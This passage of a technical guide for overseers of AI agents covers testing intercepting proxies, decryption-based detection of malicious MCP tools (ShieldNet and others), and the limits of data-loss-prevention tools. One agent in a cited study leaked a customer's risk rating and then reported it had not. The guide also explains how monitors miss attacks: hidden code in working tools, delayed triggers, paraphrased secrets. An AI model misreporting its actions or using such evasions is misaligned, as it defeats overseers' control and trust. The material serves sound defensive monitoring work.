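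2. **Try bad certificates.** Use certificates that are expired, self-signed, issued by an unknown authority or made out to a different website, then ones with MD5 or SHA-1 signatures and 512-bit keys. The proxy should refuse them all. *Browser Security Posture Analysis* (2025), which describes a tool for testing browsers, warns that a proxy may replace a faulty certificate with one the browser trusts. A page that loads through the proxy but not directly is therefore a sign of failure. The overseer should also put a certificate signed with the proxy's own key on an outside server, since four of the 13 appliances accepted one. Each test should use a new website name, because two appliances remembered earlier certificates and ignored the change. Berbecaru and colleagues' list of 49 tests is a good source of further cases.

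3. **Try revoked certificates.** Squid and mitmproxy accepted these in 2022, so an overseer should expect some proxies to fail. The comparison with a direct connection is especially important here. If curl accepts the certificate directly as well, the proxy hasn't made matters worse, but if a browser refuses it directly, the proxy has removed a protection. The overseer should also repeat the test with the issuer's revocation service blocked. All four products that Berbecaru and colleagues tested accepted certificates when they couldn't get revocation information.

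4. **Try old protocols and ciphers.** Set the test server to offer only TLS 1.1 or older, and then only broken ciphers such as RC4. Both connections should fail. It also helps to capture the ClientHello that the proxy sends to the outside server and read the list of methods it offers. If the list includes post-quantum key exchange, the most common kind appears there as X25519MLKEM768. The overseer should then check that the connection actually uses it with a server that supports it.

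5. **Look for the signing key.** Log in to the sandbox with the agent's account and try to read the key file, the proxy's settings and any backups. Then install a second copy of the proxy and compare the two root certificates. If they contain the same public key, every customer may have the same signing key. For a proxy that creates a new key for each session, check that the old one is gone after a normal shutdown and after a crash.

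The overseer should repeat the tests after every update. When Waked and colleagues tested a newer release of Cisco's appliance, it accepted certificates with 512-bit keys and expired intermediate certificates, both of which the older release had blocked.

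## How much decryption improves detection

Interception weakens some connections and puts many secrets in one place, so an overseer should know how much it improves detection. Measuring that requires running the same detector on the same traffic with and without the decrypted content. The most direct test is in *ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of MCP tools that do their advertised job while hidden code attacks the network. Without decryption, the detector's false positive rate (the share of harmless tools it wrongly flagged) rose from 2.3% to 89.7%. This difference probably overstates what an overseer would gain from decryption.

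### Harmful code in working tools

A tool that tells the time can give the right answer and also scan the company's network. The agent sees only the tool's description and its answer, so the agent's transcript contains no sign of the scan.

Yuan and colleagues built a test set of such tools from 139 real MCP servers with 1,226 tools in total. A coding agent inserted attack scripts into the tools' code without changing their descriptions or normal outputs. The scripts cover 29 types of attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attack techniques. Some upload stolen data to cloud storage or hide commands in ordinary web traffic, while others scan ports or copy the settings of network equipment.

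Another agent then used the tools to answer ordinary requests while the researchers recorded the traffic. Each attack script also sent a ping, a short message that checks whether a machine responds. The researchers kept a harmful run only if the agent called the tool and the ping appeared in the traffic. They trained their detector on 30 of the servers and tested it on the other 109, with 996 harmless tools and 18,965 harmful combinations of tool and attack.

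ShieldNet, the detector, gets its data from a packet capture and an intercepting proxy on the same machine. The researchers blocked UDP on port 443 so that programs couldn't use QUIC to avoid the proxy. Software turns the captured packets into a list of events, such as a DNS query, a TLS handshake or a ping, with the time, endpoints and a short description of each. It then inserts the decrypted requests and replies at the times they occurred. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on about 6,000 examples to label each list with the name of an attack or "benign".

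They compared ShieldNet with other detectors on single recordings of a tool in use, and the table gives some of the results. The share of attacks caught is calculated from their reported false positive rates and F1 scores (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct).

| Detector | What it examined | Attacks caught | Harmless recordings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
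| GPT-5.2 | The agent's tool calls and results | about 1% | 0.5% |
| Suricata | Captured packets | about 3% | 0% |
| Safe-NID | Captured packets | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | Events and decrypted traffic | about 66% | 84.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Events and decrypted traffic | about 75% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Events and decrypted traffic | about 75% | 12.7% |
| ShieldNet | Events and decrypted traffic | about 99% | 0.8% |

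The first row shows the risk for overseers who rely on transcripts. GPT-5.2 missed nearly every attack because the researchers had designed the tool calls and results to look normal. Three scanners that examine tools without running them did little better, and the best of them caught roughly one attack in ten.

Decrypted traffic alone wasn't enough for accurate detection either. Qwen3-0.6B, the model ShieldNet uses, flagged most harmless recordings before ShieldNet's training. Two of the most capable models available in 2026 missed about a quarter of the attacks and raised far more false alarms than ShieldNet.

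Content can even mislead a detector. In one recording, an agent asked a tool for the time in Kolkata, and the tool answered correctly while its hidden code sent dozens of requests to a piece of network equipment. GPT-4.1 was given both the conversation and the requests, but it judged the recording harmless, citing the normal conversation. ShieldNet identified the attack. The requests that revealed it used SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, and were visible without decryption.

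### Removing the decrypted traffic

To find out what decryption contributed, Yuan and colleagues removed the decrypted requests and replies and kept the events from the packet capture. They then gave the detector raw packets instead of events. These results are for whole tools, and ShieldNet counts a tool as harmful if it flags any recording of that tool. This is why the false positive rate with decryption is 2.3% for whole tools but 0.8% for single recordings.

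| What the detector examined | Attacks caught | Harmless tools flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events and decrypted traffic | 99.7% | 2.3% | 0.987 |
| Events only | 99.9% | 89.7% | 0.551 |
| Raw packets only | 72% | 38.5% | 0.669 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the attacks caught and the harmless tools correctly passed. A detector that flags everything scores 0.5, so ShieldNet without decryption was barely better than that. (The shares of attacks caught follow from the other two columns.)

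The F1 score barely reflects this collapse. Without decryption, ShieldNet still scored 0.977 out of 1, because 95% of the test cases were attacks and a detector that flags nearly everything would be right about most of them. An overseer who sees only an F1 score should ask what share of the test cases were attacks.

Decryption helped ShieldNet recognize harmless traffic but didn't help it catch more attacks. An agent regularly uploads long encrypted messages to its model provider, and Yuan and colleagues found that without decryption the detector often misclassified this traffic as data theft.

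### How many alerts would be right

In practice, well under 95% of tools are harmful. Suppose an overseer checks 10,000 tools and 10 of them are harmful. With decryption, ShieldNet would catch all or nearly all of the 10, but it would also flag 2.3% of the 9,990 harmless tools. That is about 230 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alerts would be correct.

Without decryption there would be about 8,960 false alarms, and roughly one alert in 900 would be right. If checking an alert took ten minutes, the overseer would need about 40 hours to get through the alerts with decryption, which is a week's work for one person. Without decryption it would take almost 1,500 hours, and checking the alerts would be pointless because the overseer might as well check all 10,000 tools.

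The share of alerts that are right depends heavily on how common harmful tools are:

| Harmful tools in 10,000 | False alarms with decryption | Alerts that are right | False alarms without decryption | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 230 | 4% | 8,960 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 228 | 30% | 8,880 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 207 | 83% | 8,070 | 11% |
| 9,500 (as in the test) | 12 | 99.9% | 449 | 95% |

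If only 10 of 10,000 tools are harmful, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alerts to be right. The test set is too small to show that a detector has reached that rate, because such a detector would flag only about one of the set's 996 harmless tools. The figure of 10 in 10,000 is also not measured, and if the real share of harmful tools is lower, as it could be, a larger proportion of the alerts would be false.

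An overseer can improve these odds by first running a check that doesn't require decryption. If an alarm on unexpected destinations narrowed the 10,000 tools to 200 that included all the harmful ones, ShieldNet would raise about four false alarms and 10 correct ones, and only the traffic of those 200 tools would need decryption. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. ShieldNet's false alarms mostly involved tools that exchange data with outside web services, such as advertising platforms and market-data feeds, and a destination alarm would tend to flag the same tools.

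### Whether the gain required decryption

The comparison shows only how ShieldNet performed without its decrypted input. There are good reasons to think the best detector that works without decryption would score well above 0.551.

The balanced accuracy of 0.551 with events can't be the limit of what the encrypted traffic reveals, because the detector scored higher with raw packets from the same traffic. The packets were also encrypted, and they were a cruder record of the traffic. The detector even had to cut off long packet recordings because they didn't fit in its input.

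Yuan and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the model after removing the decrypted traffic. If they didn't, the model was trained with decrypted traffic that explained each encrypted upload, then tested without it. That would measure how well the model handles missing input. A model trained only on encrypted traffic might have learned that agents upload a lot of data to their model providers.

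The pings make the result more puzzling. One of the researchers' sample recordings contains pings, so the detector may have been able to recognize some harmful runs from the marker that confirmed them. But pings are equally visible without decryption, so a retrained model could have used them in both conditions. A model that did so would have been unlikely to flag nine in ten harmless tools.

It is also unclear how much of the content the detector needed. The description of the method gives the request's method, host, path and status as examples of the decrypted fields, which would amount to request-level inspection. But a sample recording in the appendix also contains the user's question, the names of the available tools, a tool's result and the model's reply, which all come from the bodies of calls to the model provider. ShieldNet therefore had content-level access to at least some traffic.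 The researchers removed the paths and the bodies together and didn't test a version with paths only.

Such a version might have done nearly as well. In the sample recording, the path of a model call is /v1/chat/completions, which is enough to distinguish an agent's call to its model from an upload to an attacker, assuming the host is the real provider. A host-level record with the provider's name might be enough too. Bodies would matter more when an attack uses a service that the tool is supposed to contact, but the test doesn't separate those cases from the rest.

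### The missing allowlist

Yuan and colleagues didn't compare ShieldNet with a default-deny allowlist, the main alternative for an overseer who doesn't want to decrypt. They also deliberately gave the attacks addresses that harmless tools contact too, which made destinations less informative than they might be in practice. This was a sensible way to keep the detector from memorizing addresses, and a clever attacker might also use shared addresses. But an attacker who collects stolen data on a newly rented server would be easier to detect from a destination log.

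An allowlist would probably have stopped many of the attacks. About a third of the 29 types, including port scans, searches for shared drives and commands hidden in email, don't use the web. If a tool's sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy that connects to listed web hosts, most of these attacks fail whatever the traffic contains. The tool in the Kolkata example didn't need to contact any network equipment, so even a simple rule would have blocked its requests.

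An allowlist can't stop attacks that go through a service the tool needs, such as cloud storage. A fair comparison would count the attacks that get past a good allowlist and then measure how well each level of inspection detects them.

The allowlist would have to be specific to each tool server, since a list that covered every tool would permit far too much. Yuan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about ShieldNet, which flagged 22 harmless tools in their main comparison. They note that avoiding these errors would require knowing which outside services each tool is expected to contact. So ShieldNet could still use the information in an allowlist, even though it reads everything.

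The hidden code in the test ran every time the agent called the tool, which also made it easier to detect, with or without decryption. A real attacker could have the code wait a month, or run only when a file contains the word "password". The overseer would then test the tool, see nothing wrong and approve it. Continuous monitoring would be more likely to catch the attack, but ShieldNet only raises an alarm and doesn't block anything. In a live demonstration it checked the traffic after every 50 new packets, so the code could send out a short password before the next check.

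ShieldNet generalized well to attacks it hadn't trained on. Its training data left out three types of attack, including one that hides commands in ordinary web traffic, and ShieldNet caught roughly 94% of the attacks of that type. The omitted attacks still ran on every call and came from the same process of inserting scripts as the training attacks, so an attacker who had studied the detector might evade it more often.

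### A second comparison, using tool calls

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) also compared detection with and without content, but used logs of tool calls instead of captured packets. The main data set contains 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which someone had changed what the agent sent to a tool, what the tool returned, or both. For instance, someone might replace the result of a safety check with a false answer.

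Without content, the detector had the name of each tool, the length of its response and a number calculated from the arguments. With content, it had numerical summaries of the meaning of the arguments and responses. Zavrak measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher risk score than a randomly chosen normal one; random guessing would score 0.5. The same type of detector scored 0.640 without content and 0.917 with it.

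That agrees with the ShieldNet result, and here the detector was trained separately for each condition. But the attacks mostly changed the content of messages, not the sequence of tools, so a detector without content had little evidence to use. The data without content also differed from a host-level log because it included tool names, which travel in the encrypted body of an MCP request, and lacked destinations and timing, which a network observer can record.

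The advantage of content may also be partly an artifact of the dataset. The normal sessions came from eight language models, while all the attacked sessions came from one, glm-4-flash, so a detector that reads text could have learned to recognize that model's writing. Zavrak checked that the data without content didn't identify the model, but couldn't rule out that the content did.

Content didn't make the detector accurate enough to act on its own. The best simple classifier caught 93% of attacked sessions and flagged 7.1% of normal ones. In 10,000 sessions with 10 attacks, it would raise about 710 false alarms, and only about 1.3% of its alerts would be correct. On a second data set with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the classifiers flagged 21% to 31% of normal sessions and missed more than a third of the attacks.

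The attacks hardest to detect in the main data set changed only what the agent sent to a tool. The detector caught 37% of these, compared with 87% when the attacker also changed the response. Changing one file path or document number barely alters the meaning of a request. To catch such a change, a detector would need information about which file the user wanted.

Zavrak also found that when the same tasks appeared in both the training and test data, the detector without content scored 0.898 instead of 0.640, because it could recognize tasks it had already seen under attack. The detector with content gained less, rising from 0.891 to 0.992. (These figures are from a slightly different type of detector.) Other studies that reuse tasks this way could therefore make metadata look almost as good as content.

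### Detectors built for encrypted traffic

Other detectors that work without decryption flag far fewer than nine in ten harmless cases. In the tests by Li and colleagues, five of the 13 methods flagged none of the 189 harmless agent runs, but they caught only 20% to 30% of the malicious ones. Deep Fingerprinting caught most of the malicious runs and still flagged only about 1% of the harmless ones. All of these methods were trained on encrypted traffic.

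So an overseer shouldn't expect ShieldNet's 89.7% from every detector that can't decrypt. But the two sets of attacks were different. Li and colleagues used agents whose whole task was malicious, whereas a poisoned tool does its damage during a harmless task. They also put runs of the same tasks in both the training and test data. The same arrangement inflated the scores in Zavrak's experiment, so these methods might do worse on tasks outside the training data.

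Even with zero false alarms in 189 runs, the true rate could easily be 1% and might be as high as about 1.6%, or about 160 false alarms in 10,000 harmless runs.

Research on ordinary malware provides better evidence that detection can work without decryption. *Detecting APT Malware Command and Control over HTTP(S) Using Contextual Summaries* (Alageel and Maffeis, 2025) describes a detector for malware that quietly contacts its operators, of the kind used in long-running attacks on organizations. The detector combines details visible without decryption, including packet timing, the encryption methods a program offers and the mix of protocols it uses. On encrypted traffic from malware it hadn't trained on, it had a false positive rate of 0.74%. An earlier method raised no false alarms but had a lower overall score, 60% compared with the new detector's 94%.

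The detector benefits from differences between malware and people browsing the web. For example, the malware generally made fewer DNS queries, because opening a web page makes the browser look up many other sites. An agent's harmless traffic may not differ from malware in these ways, since a program that repeatedly calls the same few services behaves rather like malware. Nobody seems to have tested this detector on agents.

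### Decrypted traffic that no rule recognized

An overseer who already has intrusion detection software may hope that decrypting agents' traffic will make it useful for monitoring them. Sohail (2026), in *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, tested this with Suricata, which checks traffic against rules that describe known attack patterns. The test used a standard free collection of 44,236 rules.

Sohail, at the University of Calgary, wrote a program that imitated 11 patterns of traffic, including a person browsing, malware contacting its operator and several kinds of agent using MCP. The program sent each pattern to a mock server in three ways: over an encrypted connection, through a decrypting proxy and without encryption. It ran each combination of pattern and connection five times, for 60 seconds each time.

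Even without decryption, the opening handshake showed that the sender was a Python program and not a browser, but that is not a sign of an attack. Decryption let the monitoring tools read the full MCP messages, including method names and arguments such as terminal commands, database queries and file paths.

Suricata raised no alerts in either condition. In the runs without any encryption, two of the MCP patterns produced an average of 0.25 alerts per run. Sohail traced these to a header missing from the test program's requests. (Five runs can't average exactly 0.25 alerts, so one run was probably left out of the count.)

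The MCP messages were harmless, so Suricata was right to raise no alerts. But the test does show that decrypting the messages gave this collection of rules nothing new to match. A rule that looks for the code of a known virus won't detect an agent sending a customer list to the wrong person, since the message may be ordinary text. In the ShieldNet comparison, Suricata caught about 3% of real attacks, but it was examining captured packets in which web traffic was still encrypted. Nobody seems to have measured how many attacks on agents Suricata would catch with decryption.

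The results from RITA, a tool that looks for malware by the regularity of its connections, are even less informative. It gave every pattern a score of zero, including the imitation malware. The 60-second malware runs didn't produce the minimum number of connections RITA needs to calculate a score. Sohail attributes the zeros for MCP traffic to its irregular timing, but those runs were just as short, so the same minimum could explain them.

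Decryption would be more useful with detection rules written for MCP. Sohail suggests having Suricata track the sequence of MCP messages and check for unusual arguments or too many remote commands. Another proposal would add an MCP label to the unencrypted part of the TLS handshake. A gateway could then identify agent traffic and route it separately without decrypting it, though a hostile program could leave the label out.

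Many harmful requests look unusual only when compared with the user's task. Uploading a settings file is fine if the developer asked for it, but alarming if the agent was supposed to fix a spelling mistake. AgentBouncer, which vets a coding agent's actions, therefore gives a language model the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's reason for making it. Its network proxy supplies the method, address and body of each request. Joos and Pradel tested it on 340 attacks, of which 99% succeeded against an undefended agent and 11% against an agent with AgentBouncer. Only 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed.

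Those results can't show how much the decrypted requests contributed, because AgentBouncer also checks file access and running programs, and many of the attacks never used the network. They do support giving a detector the user's task along with the traffic. A proxy that has only the traffic has to infer what the user wanted, unless it can read the user's instructions in a call to the model provider. That is the connection an overseer has most reason to leave encrypted.

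Before committing to decryption, an overseer can measure the benefit on its own agents. It could record a few weeks of traffic in a test environment that contains no real secrets, then train one detector on the full content, another on methods and paths, and a third on destinations and timing. It should test all three on the attacks that get past the allowlist. To be reasonably confident that a detector's false positive rate is below 0.1%, the overseer would need about 3,000 harmless cases with no false alarms, including tasks that the detector hasn't seen.

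## What data-loss-prevention tools miss

An overseer who decrypts an agent's traffic will rarely have time to read it all, so software has to search it. Data-loss-prevention (DLP) tools search outgoing data for material that should not leave, such as card numbers, passwords and confidential files. Many companies already use them on employees' email and uploads. The tools detect secrets by checking for known formats, comparing text with known records or documents, or using a trained classifier or a language model. Most of these methods work only if the secret stays close to its original form, and agents routinely change the form of what they read.

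### Card numbers and order numbers

The simplest rules describe what a secret looks like. According to Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types*, each such rule in Purview, the company's DLP product, has a main pattern and supporting evidence. For an Argentine identity number, the pattern is eight digits with periods in set places, and the evidence is a related keyword within 250 characters.

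Card numbers also have to pass the Luhn check, a test designed to catch typing errors. The check doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. The number passes if the total is divisible by 10. For 4111 1111 1111 1111, a well-known test number, the total is 30. Changing the last digit to 2 makes it 31, and the number fails. Whatever the first 15 digits are, exactly one final digit works, so one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes.

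If the company in the sample session uses 16-digit order numbers and its agent sends 50,000 of them to an accounting service, about 5,000 will pass the Luhn check. Consecutive numbering doesn't help, since one in every ten still passes.

Further filters may remove some of these matches. The rule in Microsoft's *Credit card number* covers the major card brands, whose numbers start with particular digits (4 for Visa). But a company's order numbers often all start with the same digits, so checking the brand may remove all 5,000 matches or none. An older version of the rule, in Microsoft's *What the sensitive information types in SharePoint Server 2016 look for*, assigns 85% confidence if a card-related keyword or an expiry date appears within 300 characters of the number. A file of payment records could easily have one of these next to every order number.

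Stricter rules raise fewer false alarms but miss more sensitive data. In a notice about tightening the distance requirements in Purview's built-in rules, Microsoft warned that some content might no longer match. Simple reformatting can also defeat a pattern. Microsoft gives the example of bank employees who write card numbers with slashes, as in 4111/1111/1111/1111, which the built-in rule doesn't detect. The bank can add a pattern for slashes, but only after someone notices the problem.

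*Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) tested Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector of personal data, on tutoring transcripts. Presidio found about three-quarters of the personal details, but only 23% to 25% of its flags were correct, because it flagged numbers in math problems as identifiers.

### Passwords and keys

Credentials are harder to describe than card numbers because every service has its own format, and people can choose almost anything as a password. In *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023) ran nine scanners on 818 public code repositories containing 15,084 known secrets. The table shows results for three of the scanners and counts a secret as found if the scanner reported at least one copy.

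| Tool | Secrets found | Alerts that were right | Total alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's secret scanner | 36% | 75% | 1,721 |
| Gitleaks | 88% | 46% | 45,932 |
| SpectralOps | 67% | 0.3% | 1,547,994 |

Some scanners measured how random a string looked, since keys are usually random. But by this measure "ThisIsAReallyLongString" scored higher than a jumble of letters and digits. TruffleHog also wrongly reported "add-a-file-using-the-", part of the address of a GitLab help page, as a GitLab access token because it was the right length and the word "gitlab" was nearby. A coding agent might request dozens of such pages in a day. The scanners also missed secrets because they skipped certain file types or had no rule for some services' keys.

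These figures are for versions of the tools that are now several years old. The test also probably overstated how many secrets those versions could find. The candidate secrets in the collection came from searches with 761 patterns, so it contained few that no pattern would match.

The same nine scanners did worse on database credentials, according to *AssetHarvester* (2024). None found more than 41% of them, and fewer than half of each tool's alerts were correct. *AssetHarvester*'s method found 90%, with 92% of its alerts correct, by tracing which values in a program ended up in the function that connects to the database. A DLP tool that inspects only one uploaded settings file can't do this without the rest of the program.

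In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that removes sensitive details from prompts before they reach a model provider. On 1,300 synthetic prompts, pattern matching alone caught every email address, Amazon access key and bearer token (a common kind of login token), but no passwords, personal names or employee numbers. An overseer could add a rule that looks for the word "password" next to a value, which would probably catch the database password in the sample session. But in the tests by Basak and colleagues, rules like this also flagged "testpassword" and the ordinary command "pwd".

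### Trained classifiers

Names, addresses and medical details have no fixed format, so many newer tools use classifiers trained on labeled examples. A classifier can use the surrounding words to tell a bank account number from a part number. It can also recognize a card number that would fail the Luhn check because some digits are hidden.

*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a small classifier from Cisco that looks for 12 kinds of identifier. Hsu and Berlin set the alarm thresholds of this classifier and three larger detectors to give a low false positive rate on 100,000 real chatbot conversations. At those thresholds, the small classifier found the largest share of identifiers in 9 of 14 comparisons that used the test collections' original labels. They suggest using it to scan all traffic, with slower detectors checking only what it flags.

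Detectors of personal data differ most on the most sensitive details, such as health information, criminal offenses and dates of birth. Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors in *REDACT*, using 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. Presidio, which combines patterns with software for recognizing names, found 7% of the most sensitive details, while two language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 74% and 77%. Presidio found only 2% of partial details, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of an identity number, while the language models found 78% and 84%. The test covered an unusually broad range of personal data, with 51 types, and Presidio found almost nothing in many of them.

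Conventional tools can find some personal data more reliably than language models. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a language model had the best overall score but missed 22.3% of people's names in unfamiliar data, while spaCy, a conventional language-processing tool, missed 4.9%. Presidio found every US Social Security number.

In another test, *PIIBench* (2026), Presidio detected almost no Social Security numbers and none of the 23 card numbers. Differences in labeling may explain part of this contradiction. Hsu and Berlin found a benchmark that labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. When they had a language model relabel the benchmark under stricter definitions, it rejected 59% to 86% of the original labels in five categories. Two other language models agreed with the new labels in only about 70% of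 a sample of these disagreements, so the right label was often unclear. An overseer will learn more from testing a tool on a few hundred of its own agents' messages, labeled under its own rules, than from a published score.

### When an agent rewrites a secret

Data-loss-prevention tools miss confidential information when it leaves in words that match none of their patterns. Suppose a memo says, "Project Larch: close the Tilbury warehouse on March 14, 212 redundancies." An agent that has read the memo tells a supplier, "They plan to shut their Essex depot this spring, so expect smaller orders." The message shares no name, number or date with the memo, but the supplier now knows about the closure.

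Data-loss-prevention tools can miss sensitive data that an agent has paraphrased, translated or reformatted as part of ordinary work, with no intent to hide it. An agent or attacker that does want to hide data can encode it in a form a tool doesn't decode.

Document fingerprints are meant to catch altered copies. The software converts a document's wording into a compact code and looks for the same wording in outgoing files. Purview's version, described in Microsoft's *Document fingerprinting*, works best with standard forms. For example, a company might upload a blank patent application to catch completed ones. In exact mode, even a small change to the text prevents a match. In partial mode, the overseer chooses how much of the text must match, from 30% to 90%.

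Fingerprinting could still match a document that an agent has only reworded. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) measured how many short word sequences still led back to the original after a language model rewrote it. When the model simply rewrote the whole text, 49% to 70% of these sequences did, compared with 0.3% or fewer when it had a full list of phrases to change, though much of the meaning survived. A summary is harder to match than a full rewrite because it also leaves out most of the document.

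The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea looked for such leaks in everyday office work (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). They gave agents built on three models 12 tasks, including handling refunds and writing public help pages. Between 15% and 58% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the institute and the set of tasks. One agent told a customer that the company had rated their risk level "critical", then reported that it hadn't revealed this. A rule that flagged the word "critical" would flag too many harmless messages to be useful in most offices.

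The agents generally recognized passwords and API keys as sensitive. They did worse when the right decision depended on context, such as who would receive the information. DLP patterns have the same strengths and weaknesses, so they may add the least protection where agents most need it. In one task, a delivery company was allowed to know a customer's address but not the payment status, and the reverse was true for another partner. A tool that examines only the text can't tell whether a message containing either detail is allowed.

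Sometimes the leaked information has no original to compare it with. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested whether agents would reveal sensitive conclusions that no single source contained. In one case, an agent combined anonymized records with an identity check and revealed details of someone's criminal record.

### Language models as judges

A language model can compare meanings, so it can recognize a paraphrase. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) compared a model used as a judge with simpler methods on 1,000 labeled excerpts from agents' records. The agents worked with private data in healthcare, finance, law and corporate administration, and the researchers had planted unique marker strings in some of it.

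| Method | Leaks found | Harmless excerpts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Search for markers | 8% | 0% |
| Markers and patterns | 18% | 0.2% |
| Language model | 92.6% | 6.2% |
| All three | 93.4% | 4.8% |

In about 82% of the leaks that the researchers classified by type, the agent reworded the original information. For example, it might say that a balance exceeded $50,000 instead of giving the exact amount. That percentage seems to be based on 226 leaks, although more than 3,000 of the recorded runs leaked something.

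The study used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also defined leaks strictly, counting even unnecessary private data passed between agents in the same system. An overseer concerned only with data leaving the company would count fewer leaks. In a smaller test, however, agents sent unnecessary private data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, and a network proxy could catch those leaks.

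The judge's false positive rate is uncertain because the paper reports it as 6.2% in the table but 4.8% elsewhere, which is also the rate for all three methods together. Either rate would cause many false alarms. If 10 messages in 10,000 contained a leak, the judge would find about 9 of them and raise between 480 and 620 false alarms. The strictest setting the researchers tried flagged 1.2% of harmless excerpts, which would mean about 120 false alarms in the same example, but it found only 79% of leaks.

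Using a lightweight scanner to choose which messages the judge reads would reduce the number of alarms, but a scanner that relies on patterns would discard most paraphrased leaks before they reached the judge. It would be better to select messages by their circumstances, for example by choosing those an agent sends outside the company after opening a confidential file.

The judge also needs information about what is confidential and who may receive it. Baek and colleagues gave their judge specific questions for each task, such as whether any email had disclosed an API key, along with the full record of what the agent had done. A judge given only one decrypted request would have much less information. The request's text could also mislead the judge, as one model's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitors in the incident with the malicious package.

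An overseer who sends every message to an outside judge creates another copy of the confidential data. El Yagoubi and colleagues mainly used Qwen-2.5-7B, which is small enough for a company to run on its own computers.

### What vendors say their tools don't check

Some material gets past a DLP tool because the tool never examines it. According to Microsoft, Purview's document fingerprints don't work on password-protected files, files that contain only images or files larger than 4 MB. An organization can create only about 100 fingerprints. Other products have size limits too:

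- Check Point's *Known Limitations* states that its DLP doesn't apply to files over 10 MB.
- Proofpoint's *DSPM Scanning Limits and Constraints* describes a scanning engine that reads only the first 1 MB of content. A password near the end of a long log file would escape it.

Purview can also check files on users' Windows and macOS computers, according to Microsoft's *Learn about Endpoint data loss prevention*, but many agent sandboxes run Linux. The file types it monitors include .json and .java but not .yml or .py, so the settings file in the sample session wouldn't be covered. Purview's check on pasted text works only in supported browsers on Windows, so it wouldn't catch text that an agent sends with a command-line program.

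An agent can query a database and send the result without saving a file. *Microsoft 365 DLP*, a guide from the IT company Consilien, cites Microsoft as saying that its endpoint tool can't scan data that isn't saved in a file on the device.

Vendors have closed some of these gaps. Microsoft used to tell customers that its endpoint tool didn't decrypt protected files to scan them. In *Endpoint DLP classification support for Azure RMS–protected Office documents* (2026), it announced that from April the tool would scan Office documents protected with Microsoft's own encryption service. Microsoft's *Blanket protections for unscannable file types* describes a rule that restricts all files the tool can't scan. That rule could make a coding agent unusable if it works mainly with unsupported file types.

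### A confidentiality rule that Copilot ignored

A DLP rule can also fail when it has nothing to detect. Microsoft customers can label an email confidential and set a DLP policy to keep labeled emails from Copilot Chat, Microsoft's AI assistant. On January 21, 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot was summarizing these emails anyway.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's February 3 advisory, in which the company blamed a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Willing's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* quotes an administrators' notice confirming that Copilot was processing the labeled messages incorrectly. Microsoft later said its access controls had remained intact and that it had deployed a fix worldwide, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft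 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*.

The emails had the right labels, so a better pattern or classifier would not have helped. The overseer can test for this kind of failure by putting a labeled email with an invented fact in each folder and asking the assistant about it. The test is worth repeating after updates, since the software can ignore a policy that looks correct in the settings.

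### Secrets the overseer already knows

DLP tools are much more reliable when the overseer can give them the actual secrets to look for. Microsoft's Purview can compare outgoing text with a database of up to 100 million records, and Microsoft says customers can refresh that database daily. If the database lists customers' account numbers, Purview flags only those numbers, according to Microsoft's *Create and manage exact data match sensitive info types*.

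Exact matching almost eliminates false matches on the order numbers. Even if the company stored 100 million card numbers, the chance that any of 50,000 random 16-digit order numbers matched one of them would be about 1 in 2,000. Exact matching works much less well for short values. If a company has 10,000 employees with six-digit staff numbers, one random six-digit number in 100 will match. Exact matching also misses any paraphrase, and any key that the agent obtained after the last refresh.

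The overseer can plant a different marker in each document, a long random string that should appear nowhere else. If a marker turns up in outgoing traffic, somebody has almost certainly copied a document, and the marker shows which one. Markers are best for catching bulk copying, such as when an agent uploads a whole folder. Their absence proves little, because an agent that summarizes a document has no reason to include a meaningless string. In the *AgentLeak* tests, markers accounted for only 18 of the 226 classified leaks.

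Researchers are trying to make markers that survive rewriting. *SemTrace* (2026) hides a code in a research paper's meaning so that the code shows up when a language model writes a review of the paper. In early tests on two collections, the method separated marked from unmarked reviews almost perfectly. After another model paraphrased the reviews, the chance of ranking a marked review above an unmarked one fell to 88% on one collection and 96% on the other.

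An overseer doesn't have to search an agent's traffic for secrets the agent never received. A proxy can hold the credentials, and a database tool can return only the fields a task requires. In *AgentLeak*, the typical task required 3 of the 29 private fields available. When El Yagoubi and colleagues masked unnecessary fields in messages between agents, the internal leak rate fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task completion also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed data that the filter had removed.

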